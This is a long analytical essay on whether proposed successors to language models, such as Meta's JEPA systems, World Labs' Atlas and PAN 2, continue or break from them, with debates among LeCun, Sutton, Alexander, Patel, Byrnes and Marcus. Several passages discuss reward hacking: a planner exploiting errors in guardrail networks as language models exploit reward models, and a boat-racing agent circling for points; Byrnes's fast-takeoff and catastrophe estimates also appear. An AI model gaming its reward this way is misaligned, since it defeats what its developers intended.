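LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They hid large parts of each video and used the JEPA loss to train the network to predict representations of what was missing. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video without captions or labels.

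In *World Models*, a lecture at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) similarly described language-model training as removing some words from a text and training a network to restore them. He called the method's success with language astonishing. LeCun said the slowly updated target encoder in V-JEPA 2 goes back to Google DeepMind researchers who had used something like it to make reinforcement learning more stable.

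A survey of the field, also called *World Models* (2026), gives two of V-JEPA 2's results. The model recognised 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a set of short clips in which the motion matters more than the objects. When predicting what a person in a kitchen video would do next, it had the right action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time. Researchers get such results by training a small classifier on top of the finished encoder, so the scores measure how much useful information the encoder's representations contain.

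LeCun's claim that such models can detect impossible events is based on their prediction error. The system processes a video through a sliding window of 16 frames and compares the representation it predicted with the one it then computes. If a thrown ball vanishes in mid-air, the error jumps. Psychologists test infants similarly, by measuring how surprised they look.

None of this involves actions. To add them, the researchers trained the model further on 62 hours of robot recordings, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. It plans much as Tong and colleagues' navigation model did, by predicting where many possible sequences of movements would lead and looking for one that ends close to a picture of the goal. A real robot then carries out the first movement of the best sequence, and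 the system plans again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a real robot that uses the predictor and planner LeCun asked for in 2022, without a language model. It reports that the system could grasp and move objects in places where it had not trained, without a reward or practice at the particular task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. But people supplied the subgoals, such as a picture of the gripper holding a cup, so the system did not have to work out the order of steps. LeCun told an audience in Zurich that planning at several levels of detail remains unsolved and recommended it as a subject for a PhD.

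*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) examined how far ahead such a system can plan, using the later V-JEPA 2.1 and sixteen simulated robot tasks. It also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, to separate prediction errors from other problems. The learned model gave useful guidance only when the target lay close to the end of the predicted trajectory. That would explain why the given subgoals matter so much, since each one gives the model a closer target. The study also found that a world model of LeCun's kind can improve a vision-language-action policy, a robot controller that usually starts from a model trained on images and text. Such policies descend from the language models he wants to replace.

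V-JEPA 2's overall training recipe resembles the one behind chatbots, but without the text. In both, the model learns mostly from cheap, unlabelled data, and a small amount of specialised data then makes it useful.

The video model never learned any words, so it can't answer questions about a video on its own. The researchers therefore attached its encoder to a language model in the usual way. This works as a test of the video representations, but the ability to understand the question and phrase the answer comes from the language model.

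### VL-JEPA's predictions about text

VL-JEPA, from December 2025, is meant to handle language without training on tokens. *TrajPred* (2026), which adapts it for surgical video, describes three parts. A visual encoder with frozen weights turns the clip into vectors, and a text encoder turns the target text into a single vector. The predictor receives the visual vectors and the question, and is trained to bring its output close to the target text's vector.

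Suppose the clip shows someone switching off a lamp, and the reference answer is "The room goes dark". Training on tokens would penalize a model for giving a higher probability to "The light goes out". VL-JEPA's training would barely penalize that answer if the text encoder gives the two sentences nearly the same vector, so VL-JEPA can use less of its capacity for wording.

The design also reduces decoding on live video. VL-JEPA produces a stream of vectors, and a decoder needs to turn one into words only when the meaning changes. For example, the system could process an hour of video of an empty corridor without generating any text.

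*VL-JEPA* (2025) reports that its model outperformed vision-language models trained on tokens, given the same amount of training data. That is a fair comparison of the two objectives, and it favours LeCun's. However, the paper does not propose VL-JEPA as a general replacement for token-generating models, because they excel at reasoning, tool use and acting as an agent, and VL-JEPA was not tested on those tasks.

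VL-JEPA drops next-token prediction as its objective but starts training with components shaped by it. Its predictor starts from layers of Llama 3.2, one of Meta's language models, and its text encoder from EmbeddingGemma, which Google derived from its Gemma language models. The comparison with token-trained models shows that a latent objective can be a better way to continue training, but not that it could have produced those components in the first place. The failure of Dinh and Vo's T-JEPA suggests that this would be difficult.

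### LeCun's preference for planning over reinforcement learning

Frontier language models depend on reinforcement learning, and this is where LeCun's systems differ most from them. In *World Models*, the slides of an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, the planning method that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. His one exception was that an agent can use reinforcement learning to correct the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

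In Zurich he softened this. "I don't really mean abandon," he said. "I mean minimize its use." So the slide overstates his position. He still thinks, as he did in 2022, that an agent should learn mostly by observation and use rewards sparingly.

LeCun also claimed that his approach is safer. A planner's objective can include guardrails that penalise harmful outcomes, and he says nobody can jailbreak the system because it does nothing except minimise that objective. An audience member asked how an engineer would express a rule like "don't bump into the wall" when the system plans in abstract vectors. LeCun replied that each rule would need a small additional network, trained on a few examples, to estimate the relevant quantity from the representation. This weakens the guarantee, because the planner will reliably minimise the number the small network produces, even where that number is wrong.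 If the network misjudges some situations, the planner may exploit those errors, just as language models exploit the weaknesses of a reward model.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and formed the Paris-based AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. In early June it had about a dozen staff and no product. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying AMI Labs was still researching and building. He gave no product plans or dates.

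According to the April slides, AMI Labs wants to build agents that understand physical environments, have persistent memory, plan at several levels and accomplish new tasks without practice. One slide states in the present tense that the company's agents work by planning with a world model, but the results in the lecture come from Meta and universities. LeCun credits several of the methods to people who are now on the AMI Labs team, but this does not show that the company has a system of its own. It is too early to say whether AMI Labs' agents will contain a language model.

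### What the May 2026 preprints prove

Tech Times treats two preprints from late May as the first rigorous sign of whether the science behind AMI Labs is progressing as planned. LeCun is an author of both, but the listed affiliations are universities and research institutes, not AMI Labs. Neither preprint's system uses a language model.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) is a theoretical preprint on when a network that receives only pixels will recover the hidden variables that determine them. In a video of a moving ball, these are a few quantities such as position, speed and lighting.

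LeJEPA, the training method in question, has two aims. It gives related observations, such as two nearby frames, similar representations, and it uses SIGReg to spread the representations in a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution. Klindt and colleagues assume that each hidden variable z is also Gaussian and changes between observations according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how persistent the variable is. Any number the network computes from z is a mixture of a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these have shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, which add up to 1, the correlation between the two observations is

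w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

When ρ = 0.9, a network that reports z directly gets a correlation of 0.9. One that reports a purely quadratic function of z gets 0.81, and an equal mixture of the two gets 0.855. Training rewards the highest correlation, so it favours reporting z directly.

With several variables, the network recovers all of them up to a rotation or reflection. If the position is 3 and the speed is 4, a network might output −0.71 and 4.95, which is the same point rotated by 45 degrees. Neither number alone gives the position, but distances between points stay the same. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated space gives the same plan as planning with the true variables, as long as the cost also ignores rotations, as distance to a goal does. A rule about one particular variable, such as keeping a minimum height above the table, depends on the rotation. To apply it,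 the system would first have to extract the height from the mixed variables, which is the job of the small networks LeCun described in Zurich.

The preprint's main theorem shows that the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables, among worlds whose hidden variables are independent, have a stable distribution and change with added noise. For any other distribution, the most persistent feature is a nonlinear distortion of the variable, and training learns this instead of the variable itself. Many ordinary quantities are not Gaussian. A door is usually either open or shut, and a ball in a box cannot move past the walls. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

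Real training never reaches the optimum, so another theorem bounds the error. If the representations have the right spread but the loss is δ above its minimum, the squared error is at most D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11, which is small for variables with a variance of 1. With ρ = 0.99, the same δ gives a bound of about 1.7, which guarantees almost nothing. Successive video frames are very similar, so a network trained on them would have to get much closer to the optimum for the theorem to be useful.

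The theorems also don't cover whether a network can learn the effects of actions, since the planning result assumes those effects are known. LeCun told the Zurich audience that this was "not a general proof that it works in every case". *DSReg* (October 2026), a follow-up, treats the rotation as a defect and tries to recover each variable separately. It explains that older methods could use reconstruction of the original data as an anchor, which JEPA training deliberately omits.

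### Where the planners stay brittle

The other preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), introduces software for testing world models under identical conditions. Its case study uses Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel, a JEPA planner that LeCun says anyone can train on a single graphics chip, succeeded in 94% of the standard trials. DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to a frozen image encoder, reached 92%, and an older JEPA planner called PLDM reached 78%. Simple imitation of expert recordings, with no world model, reached 75%.

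On a second task, moving a cube, imitation scored 84%, ahead of LeWorldModel at 72% and PLDM at 62% and just behind DINO-WM at 86%. LeCun criticises agents that map a situation straight to an action because they cannot predict the results. That limitation evidently matters little on familiar tasks, and planning should be more useful when something changes.

Maes and colleagues therefore changed one feature of Push-T at a time. This test was harder even with no change, and LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time, so the other figures should be compared with that one rather than with 94%.

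| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Nearly all of LeWorldModel's plans failed when the background colour changed, even though the colour has no effect on how a block moves. LeCun argues for abstract prediction on the grounds that a network can learn to ignore irrelevant detail. But training encourages these networks to drop what they cannot predict, and a background that never changes is perfectly predictable, so training did little to make them ignore it. More varied training data might help. DINO-WM's performance fell less when colours changed,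 perhaps because its image encoder had learned from a wide range of pictures, but its performance was so low to begin with that the comparison means little.

Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. The errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a developer could not rely on low prediction error as a sign that a planner is ready for use. The tests used small models in simulation and do not show how a model trained on as much video as V-JEPA 2 would perform.

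### Atlas and the sale of World Labs

World Labs starts from images and geometry to model the physical world. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, co-founded it to pursue what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to model three-dimensional spaces and what happens in them. *Atlas* (2026), published on 1 September, describes World Labs' newest model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D.

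"Autoregressive" means that the model generates its output in stages, using what came before, as a language model does with tokens. "Diffusion" means that it produces images by gradually removing noise, as most image generators do. World Labs itself compares Atlas to language models, because Atlas first encodes its inputs into a context and then generates outputs that depend on it. Unlike a language model, Atlas gives every image in its context a position in three-dimensional space. A user can place a photograph of a kitchen and one of a hallway some distance apart, and Atlas will invent the rooms between them.

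Atlas can generate a minute of video along a user-specified camera path. It can also reconstruct a real place from photographs. With one picture of a garden, it invented the surrounding buildings, and with three it showed the actual ones. World Labs claims that two or three pictures are usually enough for a faithful result, that Atlas beats specialised reconstruction models, and that it improves with more computing power. Developers of language models have built their businesses on that last claim about their own models.

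Text is part of the training data, but on this account Atlas takes no weights from a finished language model. It borrows language models' architecture and their strategy of training one large network on all the data. As a world model, it covers a narrow set of actions. Moving a camera changes what is visible but not the room itself, whereas a robot needs to predict what will happen if it pulls a tablecloth. World Labs wants its models to help robots plan and offers Atlas as a way to turn recordings of real places into simulations for robotics, but it does not list planning among Atlas's abilities.

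The chip company AMD now owns World Labs. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reported the all-stock agreement on 28 September, and Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms its completion, with Li becoming AMD's chief scientist. The final price may have been slightly below $8.2 billion, as Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cites a calculation that the shares were worth about $8.0 billion when the deal closed on 13 November. AMD expects the research to show what future AI models will need from its chips, so it has a reason to keep World Labs working on large models, whatever their design.

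### PAN 2 keeps the language model

Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also argues that text is not enough. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he compares the problem to swimming, which nobody can learn from theory alone. His institute released PAN 2 on 11 November 2026. A user supplies a starting scene and describes an action in words, and PAN 2 generates a video of what would happen.

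To address the limits of language models, Xing's group built a system that uses one to predict how events will unfold and a video model to render them. The group calls the design generative latent prediction, because the system first predicts a change in its internal representation of the world and then reconstructs what an observer would see. The first step resembles LeCun's method, JEPA. LeCun rejects the reconstruction step, but it lets developers check each prediction against real footage, and it prevents the collapse that JEPA training must prevent by other means.

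Dividing the work this way might help with the weakness that SciWorldBench found in Cosmos3-Super, which often failed to show outcomes it could state in words. PAN 2's language model can work out the outcome before the video model draws anything. But Cosmos3-Super failed on most pairs even when the prompt included the answer, so a good plan does not ensure that the video model will follow it.

The institute, which developed PAN 2, says the model achieved advanced results on several benchmarks, including tests of physical consistency, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects, but WAM gives no scores. Outsiders can test these claims because the release includes the video model's weights and the code for training and running the system, under a licence that permits commercial use. The institute also says that agents can use PAN 2 to try out actions before taking them. If they do, the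 whole loop would depend on a language model, from describing the action to predicting its result.

LeCun would not accept Atlas or PAN 2 as world models. He says in his April slides that a world model should not be a simulator, a digital twin, a generative model or a video generator. The critics of language models also disagree strongly with each other about what should replace them.

### Silver and Sutton on doing without human data

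David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has the most radical goal of the group. It aims to build a system that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning, with no human data. This goes further than his 2025 essay with Sutton, in which they were willing to build on existing technology.

Silver has a good precedent in AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then from playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned only from self-play and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games without anyone's help, and no comparable simulator exists for most of what people do.

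By contrast, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, the essay's leading example, by combining a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

Ineffable has described its goal but not a network, training environment or result that would allow a comparison. A system trained without text could still depend on human knowledge through its environment, because people write the simulators and choose what counts as success. If Ineffable publishes a system, its environment's design will matter as much as the absence of text from its training data.

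Sutton's programme at Oak Lab is less strict about human data than Ineffable's. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, although he doubts that an existing language model could simply start learning continually. The methods Sutton has described, such as continual backprop, still use deep networks and gradient training. His group has published experiments on parts of the design, but Oak Lab has not publicly demonstrated an agent that combines them.

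## Are the critics' successors a continuation or a break?

Whether the critics' successors are a continuation or a break depends on which features of today's systems one considers essential. The successors that LeCun's colleagues, World Labs and Eric Xing's group have shown are all deep neural networks, trained with gradients on the same kinds of chip as language models. They are a continuation if those features are essential, but some are a break if the essential feature is imitating human text or having weights that stay fixed after training. People on both sides of the argument switch between these criteria.

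### Six criteria

The broadest criterion is whether the system is a deep network that learns by gradient training. Sutton's continual backprop meets it because, although the method adds random units, ordinary gradient training tests them. A narrower criterion is whether the network is a transformer. Two more are whether the system pretrains on human data, meaning text people wrote or video they filmed, and whether it has a generative loss, which compares the system's output with the data itself. JEPA's loss is not generative because it compares representations. The last two are whether the weights stay frozen after training and whether the system uses the hardware and engineering that language-model developers already have.

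| System | Gradient-trained deep network | Transformer | Pretraining on human data | Generative loss | Weights frozen after training | Shared hardware and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, followed by RL | Yes | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner | Yes | Yes | Video, no text | No | Yes | Yes |
| VL-JEPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but some parts began with one | Yes | Yes |
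| Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| PAN 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oak Lab's planned agent | Yes, plus new random units | Not stated | Optional | Not stated | No | At first |
| Ineffable Intelligence's planned system | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Atlas and PAN 2 match a frontier language model on all six criteria, although their makers argue that language is not enough. They differ from it in subject matter, which the criteria do not measure. V-JEPA 2-AC differs from language models in its loss and its lack of text. The two systems that would differ most from language models exist only as plans.

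Of these differences, replacing the transformer may matter least. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay about the next kind of AI, one reader pointed out that several newer architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, match transformers without clearly beating them, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the overall approach might impose a limit on all these designs, which changing the architecture alone would not remove. On either view, a developer could drop the transformer and still have much the same kind of system.

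Hardware could become a bigger difference later. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Khurram Javed defended Oak Lab's goal of a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. He conceded that this is impossible today, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more power. By Sutton's calculation, efficiency doubles every 18 months, or improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the same system would need about 2,000 watts now. Oak Lab can begin on ordinary chips, but a system that met its goal would not need a data centre.

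### Alexander's common ancestor

The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known recent case for continuity in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He responds to people who say language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, and conclude that AGI must be far away. He asks how different an approach AGI would need.

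Alexander arranges AI landmarks as an evolutionary tree: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, so his branch splits off just before the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so his splits off a little earlier. In both cases, AGI and today's chatbots would share a fairly recent common ancestor.

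The branches are more closely connected than the tree suggests. Species that have separated rarely merge again, but AI projects often do. VL-JEPA and PAN 2 both reuse parts of trained language models. On the other hand, Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks partly because the human brain is one, but this uses the term loosely, since nobody knows whether the brain learns by anything like gradient training.

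### How soon could an equal advance arrive?

Alexander then estimates the wait for an advance as large as the transformer using Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If an approach is a years old, the chance that an equal advance arrives within t years is

P = t / (a + t)

For the nine-year-old transformer, the rule gives a chance of 3/12 = 25% within three years and 9/18 = 50% within nine. For deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after 16/3 ≈ 5.3 years and 50% after 16. If the rule is correct, then Alexander's figures of three and five years are also correct.

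The rule follows from assuming that we live at a random moment in the approach's period of dominance, which lasts T years until an equal advance arrives. The elapsed fraction, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t).

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed this way of predicting durations in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, finds an error in it. The assumption that we are observing something at a random moment describes what we know before we learn its age. Once we know the age, probability theory requires us to use it to update a prior, a set of beliefs about how long such things usually last. Caves's follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age*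 (2008), concludes that nothing justifies using Gott's rule indiscriminately.

One prior that does produce the rule treats every doubling of the duration as equally likely, so a reign of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 50 to 100. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the duration, but Alexander brings in other information. He says discoveries may get harder, but fields also attract more researchers, and the two effects usually keep the time between advances roughly constant.

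If advances arrive at a constant average rate, the transformer's age doesn't affect the chance of another one soon. With one advance every nine years on average, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, close to Alexander's figure. But the two gaps on his list from the multi-layer perceptron to the transformer were 43 and 7 years, an average of 25, which gives a chance of 11%. Two gaps are too few to establish a rate, and the field is much larger than it was in 1967, so the true figure could easily be higher.

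"Lindy's law" also has more than one definition. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, defines it as an average remaining lifetime proportional to present age. If that average is nine years for a nine-year-old approach, the chance of an advance within t years is 1 − (a/(a + t))², where a is the approach's current age. The chance reaches 25% after 1.4 years and 50% after 3.7. Under Alexander's version, half of all waits are shorter than nine years, but the average is infinite because a few waits are extremely long.

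In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule would have given an 89% chance of an equal advance by 2026. By Alexander's own count, none came. This poor result does not refute the rule, because an outcome with an 11% chance sometimes happens, but the example shows that the rule gives high odds of a quick successor when an idea is young.

An equal advance would also have to be the one that AGI needs. If only one in three would be, a 25% chance falls to about 8%. Developers would then need time to scale it up. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander argues that most of that time was spent on scaling and that the computing power now exists. This is plausible for a successor that uses the same chips. However, Javed says his algorithms would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, so Oak Lab could use existing data centres but not the weights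 of existing models.

Others who expect a new approach think it will take longer. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. That makes experiments cheap, but the commenter thought such reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of an advance as large as the transformer over the same period. His estimate of 25% within three years is therefore best read as a guess near the optimistic end of a wide range.

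Astral Codex Ten also predicts that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would be confused for a few months and then try the alternatives they already know about, and progress would resume from where it had stopped, at the same rate. Laboratories do seem ready to look for new approaches. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. But there is little reason to expect a system that learns differently to improve at the same rate. It might start well behind language models and then improve much faster, or never catch up.

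### Patel's answer to Sutton

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel makes a different case for continuity, based on the training process. Sutton had distinguished sharply between imitating people and learning from experience. Patel replies that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. In each one-token episode, the model makes a guess and is rewarded for how well it predicted the real token.

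The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model samples its next token from its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token is correct. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the correct token. Reinforcement learning changes each weight w in proportion to ∂p/∂w, which equals p · ∂(ln p)/∂w. Next-token training changes it in proportion to ∂(ln p)/∂w. Both therefore push every weight in the same direction, but the push from reinforcement learning is only p times as strong.

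That factor matters a lot early in training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so a reward-based push would be about 100,000 times weaker than one from imitation. A model learns quickly by imitation because it is shown the right answer every time, even when it would almost never have guessed it.

The comparison leaves out Sutton's main objection. In pretraining, the next token is whatever a person wrote, regardless of the model's guess, whereas an agent's action changes what happens next. For example, a software agent that deletes the wrong file then has to deal with the missing file. The two kinds of training lie on one scale, as Patel says, but the model's outputs affect what happens next only when the episodes become longer.

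Patel's stronger argument is practical. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write entire applications, but it had to start from a model that already got some answers right. He borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation needed them to get from water wheels to solar panels.

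He also points to Google DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better than AlphaGo, which did use them, but both beat every human, so human data did not prevent superhuman play. AlphaZero was a continuation of AlphaGo in that it came from the same research group and used many of the same ideas, but it was also a break because its developers kept none of what AlphaGo had learned from people.

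In his interview with Patel, Sutton answered "No" when asked whether imitation provides a good starting point for learning from experience. He was more accommodating on Sequoia Capital's podcast, where he said there is no reason in principle for prior knowledge and new learning to conflict. He expects future robots to start as copies of earlier robots and keep learning.

Patel concedes that Sutton has identified real gaps, including the lack of continual learning and the dependence on human data. He suggests that a language model might learn to fine-tune itself whenever a problem does not fit in its context, which resembles what SEAL does in small models. He also thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Those successors would then have a very different design from the language models that built them.

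### The case for a break

Silver's rejection of human data is the clearest break from language models, because pretraining on that data supplies most of a language model's knowledge. *Transformer* notes that the tricks a system like AlphaZero learns for one game would not transfer to protein folding, although its way of learning might. If Ineffable's system works, it will have learned nothing from the content of the internet, even if it uses a transformer and runs on the same chips as language models.

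Javed extends the objection to data that models or simulators generate. On the podcast, he gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Training it on synthetic data would first require hiring experts to work out what the data should look like, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights. Much of today's reinforcement learning depends on experts in the same way.

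LeCun's break is narrower. He keeps deep networks, large amounts of unlabelled data and the same hardware, but rejects the generative loss. How much this changes depends on whether latent prediction can replace the generative loss or only supplement it. So far, the experiments on text favour supplementing it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues for the largest break. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns as the human brain does, to manage it. He disputes that this would be "just" another kind of machine learning, because two learning algorithms can need very different amounts of computation to do the same thing.

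His estimates are extreme. He guesses that training a system of human ability from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and at most a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once such systems did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. The whole transition might take two years at most. He does not know when it will start, but says "probably 5 to 25 years".

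The argument for a short transition again involves imitation. A language model gets much of its ability quickly by copying what people have already worked out. A system that learned everything for itself would lack that head start, so most of the effort would go into reaching human understanding. But whatever got it that far would probably take it further, as happened with AlphaZero.

In a long reply below the essay, a commenter disputes nearly every step of its argument. The commenter argues that developers would build a weak version of the new algorithm first, and that they could combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make progress more gradual. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best players. On this view, more than a year before anyone could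 train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would probably have trained a less efficient version on a large cluster, and that version would already be automating much of AI research.

This reply is more convincing than Byrnes's specific figures. His main evidence is the brain, which shows that a more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that the first version people build will be efficient or that they will improve it in two years.

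Byrnes makes a more testable argument about frozen weights in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He proposes training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices, and it would have to work through these unfamiliar ideas again for each new token, using the same weights. A human student would understand the early chapters by the time she reached the later ones, because her brain would have changed.

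Other researchers objected in the discussion that a model can write down an explanation of each idea and read it back, which would let its earlier layers use what its later layers had worked out. Byrnes answered that such notes are only another textbook, and that the model would still have to understand them with weights that had never learned the subject. Nobody has run the experiment. If he is right, frozen weights are a fundamental limit, and Oak Lab's plan is a much bigger break than its reliance on ordinary deep networks suggests. If the objectors are right, longer contexts and better notes could gradually achieve the same result. Byrnes warns against concluding from this argument alone that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

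### Who can claim credit for recent systems?

The same uncertainty about definitions affects arguments over who was right. After the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked, Marcus called it a "massive vindication" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He pointed to a 3,167-line block in the file print.ts, with 486 branch points in nested if-then rules. He argued that this is classical symbolic programming and that Claude Code is therefore a neurosymbolic system, his term for a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling.

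Marcus called for hybrids well in advance. He cites his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, a 2019 debate with the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio and a 2020 article that presented hybrids as the first of four steps. But if any ordinary code around a model makes a system a hybrid, his prediction could hardly have failed, because nearly every AI product has such code. One of his readers commented that even GPT-3 had a filter that searched its output for forbidden strings.

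Marcus's more specific prediction, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, was about hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. Claude Code nearly reverses these roles. He says that its symbolic block does pattern matching, while in a coding agent the language model decides what to do next. The leak also provides no comparison of the same model with and without the symbolic code, which he would need to support his claim about the cause.

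A robotics study from Tufts University, which Marcus also cites, fits his prediction better. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. It also solved 78% of four-block puzzles it had not seen, while the neural models solved none. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid's makers built it for this purpose, so the result does not show that hybrids plan better in general.

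Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, accuses the critics of changing their terms. In early 2025 he wrote that people who had called language models a dead end were now crediting progress to systems that were "not just LLMs". He answered that DeepSeek-R1 generates its output one token at a time, as language models always have, and contains no explicit symbolic reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, and another project, s1, needed only about 1,000. To him, this suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed from next-word prediction.

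Sanfilippo is right about R1's network, but he chooses the definition that favours his side, because R1's training included reinforcement learning, which pretraining lacks. Sutton had complained that language models have no goal and no way to learn from being wrong, and reinforcement learning gave R1 a limited form of both. Critics who said in advance that next-token prediction needed this addition can fairly count R1 as support, but not those who said that no system built on next-token prediction could ever reason usefully. Sanfilippo names none of the people he is criticising, so readers cannot tell from his post which of them made the stronger claim.

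Similar care is needed with LeCun's remark that a system which searches among many candidate answers is no longer a pure language model. That may be a reasonable use of the term, but it would excuse a failed prediction if he had not made that distinction beforehand.

Byrnes has taken a greater risk of being wrong. In *Foom & Doom 1* he defines "LLM" broadly, to include models that process images and video, later training stages, tools and surrounding software. His prediction about founding a company applies to all of these, so it would still be wrong if a system succeeded by adding any of them. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his claim that language models would plateau, and admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how capable they had become. He still thinks they will remain weaker than people at work far from anything in their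 training data.

### What this means for scepticism about AI risk

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no strong reason to expect a better approach within five or ten years if language models will not scale to AGI, and called this "a big sigh of relief". This sceptic's inference requires both that language models fail to scale to AGI and that a successor is slow to arrive.

Continuity makes the second condition harder to defend, because a new approach that can use existing data centres, training software and engineers will take less time to develop than one that cannot. Alexander's figure of 25% within three years is shaky, but the sceptic needs the true figure to be close to zero, and nothing in the history of the field justifies that. Even a long wait would not remove the problem, since, as Byrnes points out, people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change.

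Byrnes is more certain than most that language models are the wrong route, yet when his interviewer pressed him for a probability of catastrophe, he gave 90%. That number is a personal judgement, but it shows that someone can doubt language models and still worry about AI.

A clean break might increase the danger. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, and developers can then adjust it to be honest and helpful. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Marblestone says developers may have "dodged a bullet" by building products on human text first.

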